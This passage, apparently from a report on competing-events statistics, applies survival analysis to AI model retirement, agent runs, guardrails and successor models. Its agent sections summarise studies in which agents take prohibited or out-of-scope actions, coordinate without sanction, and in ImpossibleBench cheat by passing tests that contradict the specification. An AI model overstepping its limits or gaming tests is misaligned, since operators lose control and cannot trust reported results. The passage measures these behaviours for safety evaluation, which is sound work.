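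Kawahara and colleagues found that unmeasured common causes generally distorted the controlled direct effect more than the separable one, though they caution that this may not hold in every setting. A likely reason is that the analyst has to construct both of the risks compared in the controlled direct effect, but only one of those compared in the separable direct effect, because the other can be observed directly in the trial. The selective-retirement example fits this pattern, since an analyst who ignored the sensitivity of customers' data would estimate a controlled direct effect of −13.1 points, even further from zero than the −9.4 for the separable effect.

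The largest differences were in variance. When nearly everyone in some subgroup had the competing event, the variance of the controlled estimate was up to 100 times that of the separable one. Without such a subgroup, it was at most a little over twice as large.

In a reanalysis of the first 50 months of the estrogen trial, estimates of the separable and controlled direct effects were similar up to 24 months, after which the controlled estimates became more extreme. The separable estimates had narrower confidence intervals, and their largest weight was 3.4, compared with 14.4 for the controlled estimates.

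Stensrud and colleagues had earlier used the trial to estimate how well a hypothetical drug with only estrogen's cancer-fighting effect would work. The three-year risk of dying of prostate cancer was 21% on placebo, 14% on estrogen and 15% on the hypothetical drug. Of the seven-point apparent benefit, about six points would therefore come from suppressing testosterone and about one from patients dying of something else first. This agrees with Valtanen and colleagues' later analysis. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide (15% to 28% for placebo and 9% to 21% for the hypothetical drug), and Stensrud and colleagues adjusted for only the same four characteristics as Young and colleagues.

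### Deployments that would escape retirement either way

Another approach avoids both the split filter and the world without retirement. It looks only at deployments that would escape retirement whether or not they had the filter. Let Dᵃ = 1 if a deployment would retire without a leak by the horizon under assignment a. The survivor average causal effect is

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | D¹ = D⁰ = 0]

According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), James Robins proposed this effect in 1986, and Donald Rubin and Constantine Frangakis later named such groups principal strata. Because nobody in the group has the competing event under either treatment, the competing event can't explain the result.

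Nobody can identify the deployments that would escape retirement both with and without the filter, because the provider never sees the same deployment under both conditions. The like-for-like comparison of hazards has the same problem. In Case A, 29.0% of unfiltered deployments and 55.4% of filtered ones escape retirement for 36 months, so the deployments that would escape both ways could make up anywhere from 0% to 29.0% of the total. A larger trial would estimate the two percentages more precisely without narrowing that range.

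Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional separable effects*, add that the group may be highly unusual. In Case A, a deployment can avoid retirement by lasting 36 months or by leaking first, and without the filter almost all of those that avoid it do so by leaking (28.4 of the 29.0 points). So unless the group is tiny, most of its deployments would certainly leak without the filter. The effect on them would be a poor guide to the effect for an ordinary customer.

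Stensrud and colleagues offer an alternative for outcomes that exist only while a model is in service, such as the share of its answers in month 12 that contain confidential data. They compare blocking with no blocking among the deployments that would remain in service at a fixed setting of A_D. If blocking doesn't affect retirement, the same deployments remain with or without it, so a trial that assigned the two parts separately could identify these deployments by checking which ones are still in use.

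### Does harm avoided by retirement count as success?

The filter in Case B and the monitor that alerts customers to near misses both have a separable direct effect of zero, because they reduce leaks only by causing the model to be retired earlier. Whether to credit them with that reduction is a value judgment, and hospitals face a similar one when they count infections.

A patient can catch an infection in intensive care only while staying there, so *Risk factors for the development of nosocomial pneumonia and mortality* treats discharge and death as competing events. A longer stay can greatly increase the total risk of infection. *Multiple time scales in modeling the incidence of infections* compares the risk of infection with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, between the sickest and least sick intensive care patients. For the sickest, the hazard ratio was 1.52 (95% confidence interval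 1.00 to 2.32), but the subdistribution hazard ratio was 5.79 (3.82 to 8.76). The sickest patients also died faster, which by itself would have lowered their risk of infection. The gap between the two ratios therefore suggests that hospitals discharged them much more slowly, leaving more time for an infection. A unit that discharged patients sooner could have fewer infections without improving its hygiene.

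*Competing risks modeling of length of hospital stay enhances risk-stratification*, a study of 15,463 children in four Malawian hospitals, lists fewer hospital infections among the benefits of shorter stays. But in that study a stay also ends when a child dies, moves to another hospital or leaves without permission. All of these rule out a later infection on the ward, so a hospital could have fewer infections because more children died, which would not be an improvement.

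Retirements differ in the same way. The monitor's indirect effect should count as a benefit, because its purpose is to get dangerous deployments retired. But the provider could have matched the filter's result in Case B by making the service unbearably slow, and calling that a safety success would be odd.

In Case A, the opposite question is whether the extra 19.2 points should count against the filter. Few people would object to a treatment that keeps patients alive longer because it also gives them more time to catch infections. Keeping a model longer is a much smaller gain than keeping a patient alive, particularly if the customer would otherwise have moved to a safer model. If customers stay on the old model because of the certificate, the provider can drop the certificate and keep the blocking, and the 36-month risk would be 16.4% instead of 35.6%.

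## What do studies of AI agents show when the end of a run preempts harm?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by running programs, editing files or filling in web forms. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the last action. A safety measure can lower the rate of harm in runs simply by ending more of them early, much as the filter in Case B reduced leaks by driving customers away. Few published evaluations record enough data to distinguish such a measure from one that makes the agent's actions safer.

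A run fits the theory of competing events more closely than a deployment does. Once an agent has finished its task, it has nothing left to do, so it makes little sense to ask what harm it would have caused if the run had continued. With a deployment, the provider can postpone the shutdown, so we can at least imagine one that never ends. Runs are also easier to study because the evaluator can log every action and repeat the same task many times, with and without the safety measure.

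As with leaks, though, harm doesn't necessarily end a run. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted risks such as malicious instructions in 328 office tasks and ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on each. In 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68%), the agent attempted or caused something prohibited, and in 4,344 of those it also completed the task. A study of first harms therefore follows each run, like each deployment, only until its first harm. Zhou and colleagues also put runs with missing records in a separate category so that missing information isn't counted as a safe ending.

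### Endings that compete at every attempt

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task within its approved limits (probability s), stop safely by declaring the task infeasible or passing it to a human (probability g), or take an action that has an effect outside its limits (probability e). If none of these happens, it tries again, up to a total of K attempts. A monitor that can end runs adds a fourth outcome, with probability d.

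These probabilities are hazards, because they apply only to runs that are still going. If they are constant and add up to h, the cumulative risk of an out-of-scope action is

risk by attempt K = e/h × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

This is the earlier formula for cumulative risk, with attempts in place of continuous time. The first two rows of the table are Bouke's example, and the others apply the formula to more illustrative values.

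| Completion (s) | Safe stopping (g) | Out-of-scope action (e) | Risk in 10 attempts | Completed in 10 attempts | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 65.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 32.4% | 0% | 33.3% |

In the first two rows, the agent is as likely to complete the task as to overstep its limits, but the risk of overstepping over ten attempts is 9.1% in the first row (Bouke gives 9.2%) and 44.6% in the second. The risks differ because most runs in the first row are still going after ten attempts, while most in the second have ended. The ratio of the two hazards is enough to determine the risk only if the agent can keep trying indefinitely.

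In the third row, the agent also stops safely in a fifth of its attempts. Its hazard of an out-of-scope action is still 0.10, so the hazard ratio compared with the second row is 1. The risk, however, falls from 44.6% to 24.8%. Completions fall by the same amount, because the agent is as likely to stop on tasks it would have finished as on those where it would have acted out of scope.

An agent loses nothing by stopping when it can't complete the task within its limits, as in the last two rows. Without safe stopping, the risk in this case approaches 100% as the budget grows, but with safe stopping at 0.20 it never exceeds a third. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also reaches the 100% limit for a model with only one kind of ending, where an agent that keeps meeting opportunities to break a safety constraint almost surely breaks it eventually.

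Real incidents suggest that impossible tasks matter. Bouke reviewed 22 published reports of agents that exceeded or tried to exceed their limits. In six of them, the agent couldn't have completed its task within those limits, and in 13 it carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Bouke also calculates, from OpenAI's figures on one incident, that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as the others to feature in unsanctioned coordination between agents. This figure compares shares of tasks. It isn't a hazard ratio because OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts.

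In another incident, an agent repeatedly tried to give up, but a misconfiguration kept the run going, so its hazard of safe stopping was zero. Bouke therefore separates an agent's tendency to try to stop from the chance that the surrounding software then ends the run.

### Blocking an action or ending the run

Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope action into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent tries such an action at a given attempt and b is the probability that the action succeeds if tried. In one study that Bouke cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41%. Halving either factor halves the hazard. Training mainly changes a, and access permissions mainly change b, though an agent may behave differently after being blocked.

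A filter that blocks an action lowers b but lets the agent try again, while a monitor that ends the run adds a competing event. Many safeguards do both, so a single count of harms mixes the two effects.

The formula also gives the largest budget of attempts that keeps the risk below a given tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, the agent in the first row of the table could have five attempts. The agent in the second row could have none, because its first attempt carries a 10% risk. If the first agent also stopped safely in a fifth of its attempts, its risk could never exceed 4.5%, so it would need no limit. These limits assume constant hazards. An agent with access to its remaining budget may take risks on its last attempt that it would otherwise avoid, and hazards measured with one budget would then not carry over to another.

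### What evaluations record

To estimate these hazards, an evaluator needs to know how each run ended and at which attempt. Bouke checked 102 evaluations of multi-step agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for both. Evaluators recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification in 87 evaluations. They recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome in only 26, and both kinds of outcome in only 20. In 79, they didn't separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. In none did they record everything needed to estimate all the hazards.

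An exhausted budget is a form of censoring, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. A safe stop is a competing event, because the agent ended the run itself and a larger budget would not change the outcome. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs end in an out-of-scope action within ten attempts, 40 end in completion, and the evaluator reports the other 50 only as failures, whether the agents stopped deliberately or ran out of budget. A larger budget would leave the risk at 10% if all 50 agents had stopped deliberately, but could raise it to as much as 60% if all 50 were still trying when the budget ran out.

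Evaluators also count attempts in different units. Bouke found 17, including single tool calls, conversational turns and minutes. A hazard of 0.01 per tool call isn't comparable with one of 0.01 per minute. A study of how reasoning effort affects rule-breaking came closest to meeting Bouke's requirements. It released the full records of 840 runs but had no category for an agent that stopped.

The exact counts are uncertain. A second reader checked 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers. The two agreed in 87% of cases on whether the evaluators had recorded safe stopping, but in only about three quarters on whether the evaluators had separated exhausted budgets from failures. Depending on how one resolves unclear cases, the 26 could rise to 38 and the 79 to 90. Bouke also chose the questions to suit his model, and some of these evaluators never meant to estimate a hazard.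 But even on the most generous reading, no evaluation meets all his conditions.

### Runs made safe and runs cut short

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, report enough detail to separate the two ways a guardrail can reduce harm. They took ordinary computer tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and added hazards to the environment. For example, one task is to clear a browser's YouTube history, and the added hazard is history from other sites, which a careless agent would delete too. Each of the 45 tasks has a safe solution.

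The guardrail, a second model, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If it blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent can propose another. After three blocked proposals in the same situation, the run ends.

| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Task completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
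| Run halted | – | 2 (4.4%) |

With the guardrail, the agent completed two fewer tasks unsafely and the same number safely. One task that it had completed unsafely without supervision became a safe success, and another ended in a halt. The guardrail also halted the agent on a task that it had completed safely without supervision. Half of the reduction in unsafe completions therefore came from halting a run, and the number of safe completions stayed the same only because one gain offset one loss.

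These numbers are far too small to show that the guardrail works. If the guardrail made no difference, two changes in unsafe completion would both be improvements a quarter of the time. Agents also behave somewhat differently each time they attempt a task, so a second run without the guardrail might have produced a few changes like these. We also can't be sure that the halted unsafe run would have ended badly, because the evidence for that comes from a different run.

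Repeated runs would answer these questions. An evaluator could run every task many times under four conditions: no guardrail, blocking without halting, random halts at the guardrail's rate, and the full guardrail. This resembles the trial that separates the effect of a filter's blocking from that of its certificate, and nobody would be harmed in a test environment. To estimate the controlled direct effect of blocking, the evaluator could let the agent keep proposing actions instead of halting it, although the agent might never find one that the guardrail accepts.

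A larger test has the same ambiguity. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that predict an action's consequences and send risky actions back for revision. One such guardrail raised the safety scores of all four agents tested on digital office tasks. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the safety score rose from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, while the task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. These averages don't show whether the agent followed the rules better or just did less.

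On simulated household tasks, Zhao and colleagues also counted confirmed safe successes, which exclude unfinished tasks. With the guardrail, the share of these runs rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three agents. The guardrail's apparent benefit therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator counts harms avoided or tasks completed safely.

### Letting a model hand the task to a human

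A safety measure can also let the agent end the run itself. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. A solution can pass the tests only by violating the specification, so they count every pass as cheating. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were flawed, but the standard set-up had no way to end the run. After each failed submission, the model received feedback and had to continue.

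When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the task for a human, the cheating rate on one set of 349 tasks fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The drops for GPT-5 and o3 are too large to attribute to chance, but their cause is unclear because Zhong and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in a flag, or when.

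By Bouke's formula, if GPT-5 had up to ten submissions and a constant hazard of cheating, a cheating rate of 54% would mean a hazard of about 0.075 per submission. The rate could fall to 9% with that hazard unchanged, a hazard ratio of 1, if the model flagged the task in about three quarters of its attempts. It could also fall that far without any flags if having the option to flag cut the hazard to about 0.009, a hazard ratio of about one eighth. Bouke considers the result consistent with more frequent stopping but notes that adding an option can change everything a model does.

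A constant hazard describes these results only roughly. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating from 33% to 38%. If every submission had carried a 33% risk, the risk over ten submissions would have been 98%. Either models are much more likely to cheat on some tasks than on others, or they do most of their cheating before the first submission, since they can test their code as they go.

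Every task in this test is impossible, so ending a run early never prevents a legitimate success. On the original, solvable tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the option reduced performance only slightly, so the models weren't flagging everything. The option therefore looks more like the monitor that retires dangerous deployments than the filter that drives all customers away.

An evaluator could learn more by recording the flag and then telling the model to continue. The share of flagged runs in which the model then cheated would show how much cheating the early endings had preempted. However, a model that has asked for help and been refused may not behave like one that never had the option.

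### Studies that follow only one kind of event

Several researchers have applied survival analysis to agents and conversations, but they usually model a single event and no competing ending. Whether this is a problem depends on how a run can end.

The end of a run causes no harm in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). The study adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. Agents based on eight models chose at each of 20 steps whether to wait or take the smaller reward, and in 14,025 of 84,540 runs (17%) an agent took it early. The risk was highest at the first step, when about 6% took it. Agents told to act as a child had nearly nine times the odds of taking it at a given step as those told to act as an adult.

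Bogdanov and colleagues treated runs that reached step 20 as censored at that step. Taking the reward was the only way to end a run early, so there was no competing event, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate they used gives the actual cumulative risk.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, similarly continued every conversation until the model gave a wrong answer or had faced eight challenges. They asked nine models factual questions, kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then challenged that answer. Abrupt changes between consecutive prompts sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. But the hazard was lower when the prompts had shifted more in total, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models adapt.

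Selection could produce the same pattern. If a model has already withstood several large shifts in a conversation, the question is probably one it answers reliably, so the hazard in those conversations would be low even if no model adapted. Keeping only correct first answers ensures that every conversation starts free of the event, but it also leaves a weaker model with fewer and probably easier questions. In ordinary use, a person may also end the conversation before the eighth challenge, for example because the first answer satisfied them, and so never see a later wrong answer.

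The gap between a test and ordinary use is even larger in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025). They study how many times a model can answer the same prompt before it produces something unsafe, such as toxic language. Unsafe answers may be as rare as one in a million, so most tests end before one appears. Davidov and colleagues decide how many answers to generate for each prompt before they see any, so the answers don't affect when the test ends. From these data they calculate a number of answers that the model will give without an unsafe one for, say, 90% of new prompts.

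Users don't decide in advance how many answers to request. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Over 1,000 answers, the risk of at least one unsafe answer is 63%. If a user instead stops at the first satisfactory answer, and half of all answers are satisfactory, the risk is only about 0.2%. The first number is a net risk, which suits a provider setting a usage limit or worrying about an attacker who will keep trying. The second is the cumulative risk for an ordinary user. (These values are illustrative.)

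Even without competing events, an apparent change in hazard during a run can be misleading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer to complete. Several analysts have treated human working time as the time scale and failure as the event, and concluded that an agent's hazard of failure declines as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can arise when the hazard within each task is constant or even rising, because an agent fails the hard tasks early and the remaining ones are easier. The genetic example, in which a benefit seemed to fade, has the same explanation.

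An evaluator can run an agent on the same task twice, which has no equivalent with patients. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all runs on tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, both runs will succeed on a quarter of them. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed on half. Comparing the two runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which a single run of each task can't show.

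Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. For the five most advanced models in the older of two data releases, the results are evidence against a hazard that stays constant or falls throughout a task. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Both results rest on assumptions that we can't verify from the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. A firmer answer would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

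## Does retirement end people's exposure to harm?

Once an agent's run is over, no more harm can happen in it. Retiring a model likewise stops it from leaking a customer's data, but the customer usually has the same work to do the next day and gives it to a successor, which can leak the data too. Retirement is therefore a competing event if the question is whether this model will harm the customer, but not if the question is whether any model will. The second question is about user-level risk, the probability that some model has harmed the user (the customer, in the running example) by the horizon.

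### Where customers go

Kim matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to official retirements, and 3,933 of them concerned models that had already shut down. In 2,236 of those, the developer named the replacement. Between 68% and 74% of these developers stayed with the provider that had retired their model, typically moving to its designated successor. Another 16% added a second provider, and only about 8% switched providers. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch than the others.

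These percentages show where developers went if they moved, but not how many moved, because someone who abandons a project or gives up on AI leaves no such change in the code. Two coders also checked a sample of 300 matched changes and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations, although the share switching provider was about the same among those.

Users of consumer products may switch models without choosing to. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations continue on newer models by default. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, also move automatically to the closest newer model.

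### Calculating user-level risk

Let λₛ be the monthly hazard of harm with the successor, and suppose that customers start using it on the day they retire the old model. A customer can reach time t unharmed in two ways. The old deployment may still be in the risk set, which has probability exp(−(λ + μ)t). Otherwise, the customer retired it at some earlier time u and has had no leak since. The probability of retiring without harm just after u is μ exp(−(λ + μ)u)du, and the probability of no leak in the remaining t − u months is exp(−λₛ(t − u)). Adding up over every possible u gives

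P(no harm by t) = exp(−(λ + μ)t) + ∫₀ᵗ μ exp(−(λ + μ)u) exp(−λₛ(t − u)) du

User-level risk is 1 minus this probability. With constant hazards, the integral equals

μ × [exp(−λₛt) − exp(−(λ + μ)t)] / (λ + μ − λₛ)

The successor will be retired too, but that changes nothing as long as the model after it is equally hazardous.

The table applies the formula to the three cases, for a successor as hazardous as the old model without the filter (λₛ = 0.04) and for one that is half as hazardous (λₛ = 0.02). The "old model only" columns repeat the cumulative risks given earlier. All values are illustrative.

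| | 12 months, old model only | 12 months, λₛ = 0.02 | 12 months, λₛ = 0.04 | 36 months, old model only | 36 months, λₛ = 0.02 | 36 months, λₛ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 23.2% | 31.3% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| Case A: the measure prolongs service | 18.5% | 21.3% | 23.7% | 35.6% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| Case B: the measure only hastens retirement | 11.6% | 26.1% | 38.1% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 76.3% |
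| Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone | 12.7% | 21.3% | 28.6% | 16.4% | 51.3% | 70.7% |

In Case B, if customers move to an equally hazardous model, the 12-month risk is 38.1% with or without the filter, so the apparent halving of the risk disappears.

In Case A, by contrast, the filter raised the old model's 36-month risk by 7.3 percentage points. But while filtered customers stayed on that model, most unfiltered customers had moved to a successor that could also leak. Once we count the successor's leaks, the filter lowers the risk by 8.0 points if λₛ is 0.02 and by 15.6 points if λₛ is 0.04.

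Both risks defined earlier are special cases of this formula. If λₛ is zero, user-level risk equals cumulative risk, so anyone who reads cumulative risk as the danger to a customer assumes that successors never cause harm. If λₛ equals λ, user-level risk equals net risk, because changing models makes no difference to the customer's risk.

The controlled direct effect has a more practical meaning when customers move to a successor model after retirement. Suppose the provider runs the same filter on the successor, for the same customers, and the successor is otherwise as hazardous as the old model. The 36-month user-level risks in Case A are then 51.3% with the filter and 76.3% without it, a difference of −25.0 points, which equals the controlled direct effect. This result doesn't require preventing any retirements, but it does require the hazards to stay the same when customers move.

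The formula assumes that every customer moves immediately. If some give up AI, their risk after retirement is zero, and part of the apparent benefit in Case B returns. If 30% of the customers who retire the model gave up AI, the 12-month risks with λₛ = 0.04 would be 33.7% without the filter and 30.2% with it, which is still far from a halving.

A short delay before the move matters less. Of the code changes that Kim found after a shutdown, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. If every customer in Case B spent one month without a model, the 12-month risks would be 36.4% and 35.7%.

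Losing access to a model can also cause harm. In 8% of the genuine migrations in Kim's sample, the software had been hiding the failure, for example by returning an empty result or an apologetic message. One breed-identification application answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A similar fault in a medical application could be dangerous, but user-level risk as defined here wouldn't include it because no model would be involved.

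### How safe is the successor?

The results depend heavily on λₛ, which providers rarely know when they retire a model. OpenAI introduces its list of retirements by saying it is launching "safer and more capable models". Successors may well be safer on the same task, but customers may use a more capable model for riskier tasks, such as searching files they would not have given its predecessor access to.

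A retired model's recommended replacement can reach different verdicts on many of the same cases. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compared models on 50 cases in which each model had to approve or decline something. Two of the models were replacements recommended by Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the recommended replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reversed 19 of the older model's 50 verdicts (38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 52%). GPT-OSS 20B, the recommended replacement for Llama 3.1 8B, reversed 32 of 50 (64%).

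Random variation explains very little of this, since the verdict changed in only about 2% of cases when the same model judged the same case three times. The settings may explain more, because the Llama models could write at most 120 tokens (pieces of words), while the GPT-OSS models could write 900 and had a reasoning setting turned on. The 64% figure is less informative than it looks because Llama 3.1 8B had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so any stricter model would have reversed many of its verdicts. Ku and Siddiqui made both comparisons using data already collected for another purpose, and they treat the 38% as the stronger result.

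Fifty of the 51 reversals went from approval to refusal. The successors may therefore have been safer if the harm comes from wrongful approvals, but worse if it comes from wrongful refusals. The test shows that a provider can't assume λₛ equals λ, but it doesn't show which is larger.

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models before switching, but developers seldom run such checks. In Kim's study, only 4.5% of the code changes mention an evaluation or a regression suite (a set of tests for whether software still behaves as it did), and 11% add some kind of check to the code.

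A filter that keeps customers on the old model longer can raise their overall risk if the successor is much safer. In Case A, the filter raises the 36-month user-level risk whenever the successor's hazard, λₛ, is below about 0.008, a fifth of the old model's hazard without the filter. With λₛ = 0.005, the risk is 38.0% without the filter and 40.4% with it. At 12 months, the filter lowers the risk even if the successor never leaks, because customers have spent few extra months on the old model by then.

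By the same reasoning, the annoying filter in Case B can reduce customers' risk even though it stops no leaks. If it drives them to a model half as hazardous, their 12-month risk falls from 31.3% to 26.1%. If they move to a more hazardous model, with λₛ = 0.06, their risk rises from 43.8% to 48.0%.

So far, λₛ has been the same for every customer. But some of the danger may come from the customer rather than the model, and that part would follow the customer to the successor. This matters for the monitor that alerts customers to near misses, because it lowered the cumulative risk from 12.6% to 4.6% by getting dangerous deployments retired.

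If those deployments were dangerous because the customers had left sensitive files where any model could find them, customers with a near miss would be just as likely to have a leak with the successor, and 14% of all customers would have a leak with or without the monitor. If the danger instead came from a flaw in the old model that the successor lacks, every customer who moved would have the ordinary 5% risk. The user-level risk would then be 13.1% without the monitor and 5.9% with it, so almost all of the monitor's benefit would remain. The number of leaks from the old model would be the same in both cases.

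Measuring user-level risk also removes the false benefit in the selective-retirement example, where the filter's only effect was to drive away customers with sensitive records. If each customer's hazard stayed the same with the successor, 36.5% of customers in each group would have a leak within 12 months. A provider could find this by following all its customers to their next models and counting those who had a leak, but it couldn't track many of the customers who moved to a competitor.

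### Partial and temporary retirement

After some retirements, even the retired model can cause further harm, because some people can still use it or the provider later brings it back.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from different products at different times. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep the model, describes how OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025 and restored it after users objected. OpenAI explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, 641 days after its release by Wu's count, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could use it in custom GPTs until April 3. Developers still have access, and OpenAI says some may be able to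 buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

For most ChatGPT users, exposure to GPT-4o therefore ended well before its official retirement, but some developers will keep using it long afterward. Even users who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

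Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the retirement as partial. All paying users of its chatbot can still choose the model, and developers can request access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally.

A model can also stay available after its developer retires it because another company hosts it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude Haiku 3 for 143 days after Anthropic stopped serving it, until September 10, 2026. Amazon served one of Cohere's models for 11 months after Cohere retired it.

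Groq's deprecation of the two Llama models affects only Groq's customers, because the models' weights are open. Abraham and Bucknall add that users of open-weight models may modify them substantially. Each copy may then have its own hazard, which makes "harm from this model" ambiguous.

Governments can interrupt a model's service too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026).

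An analyst who stopped collecting data on June 20 would have recorded every deployment of Fable 5 as retired, but data through July 2 would have shown a 19-day pause. Mistaking a pause for retirement can make the risk estimate much too low. Suppose the old model in the running example has no filter, and its provider withdraws it after three months for 19 days. All the remaining customers then return, and nobody leaks data or leaves during the pause. The 12-month cumulative risk is 22.8%, compared with 23.2% without a pause. If the analyst stopped following the deployments when the pause began and counted them as retired without harm, the estimate would be 9.8%.

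A model that returns after being withdrawn may differ from the earlier version. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted its controls after Anthropic had added more safeguards. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that Fable 5 would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer who used Fable 5 in both early June and July therefore had different safety measures in the two periods and, for some requests, a different model. Treating the two periods as one deployment would assume the hazard stayed the same, when it may have changed.

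### Harm that appears after retirement

A leak happens while the model is running, but other harms can appear after it is retired. For example, a model may write code with a security flaw that an attacker finds months after the customer has switched models. Retirement stops the old model from writing more bad code but doesn't remove the code already in use. If the event of interest is the attack, retirement isn't a competing event, because the attack can still happen. Retirement is a competing event, as before, if the event of interest is the model writing the flaw.

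Mixing up the two events can make a safety measure look better than it is. Suppose a model without a filter writes its first serious flaw with a monthly hazard of 0.04. Customers retire the model with a monthly hazard of 0.10, whether or not it has written a flaw. Once a flaw exists, attackers exploit it with a monthly hazard of 0.10, and nobody repairs it first. A filter like the one in Case B leaves the flaw hazard unchanged but raises the retirement hazard to 0.30. The table gives the illustrative 12-month risks of an attack through that first flaw.

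| | Without the filter | With the filter | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks while the model is in service | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.33 |
| All attacks, including those after retirement | 11.8% | 6.8% | 0.58 |

If the provider stops following deployments when customers retire them, it will conclude that the filter prevents two thirds of attacks. The true reduction is about two fifths, and only because the model has less time to write flawed code. The successor may also write flawed code, which would shrink the reduction further.

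A retired model's output can remain in use. A count of harms during the model's service would miss, for example, any harm from errors that Claude Sonnet 3.5 introduced into biomedical papers published after its retirement.

Late harms are also harder to trace. Ku and Siddiqui note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep specified documents for ten years but automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Neither rule requires the provider to keep the model available. If an attacker exploits a flaw in AI-written code a year after the model's retirement, the customer may have no log showing which model wrote the code and no way to test whether that model tends to write such flaws. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, which would let the company itself run such tests later.

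### New models under old names

To follow users from one model to the next, researchers need to know when the model changed. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to an AI system that materially affects users' experience, without a matching public disclosure. The provider may have retrained the model, or changed a filter, the model's standing instructions or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

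A study of nine companies that sell access to their own models found that all nine offer names that refer to a particular version. Many customers use a general name instead, and only two of the companies publish a central list showing which version each general name refers to. None gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one described in its published safety evaluation. One researcher scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence behind the scores.

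The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available continuously since May 2024, but over 19 months it referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so they weren't silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. Still, an analyst who identified deployments only by model name would have counted one long deployment instead of several short ones.

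Google has announced similar changes. In its release notes of September 18, 2026, it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". Less than seven weeks later it deprecated two of them. *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), an article on the developer news site Firerun, quotes the deprecation notice, under which Gemini 3.8 Flash would answer all requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro from December 1. The article notes that a mobile app with the old model name in its code keeps using that name until people update the app. Those people probably haven't read the notice, even if the developer has.

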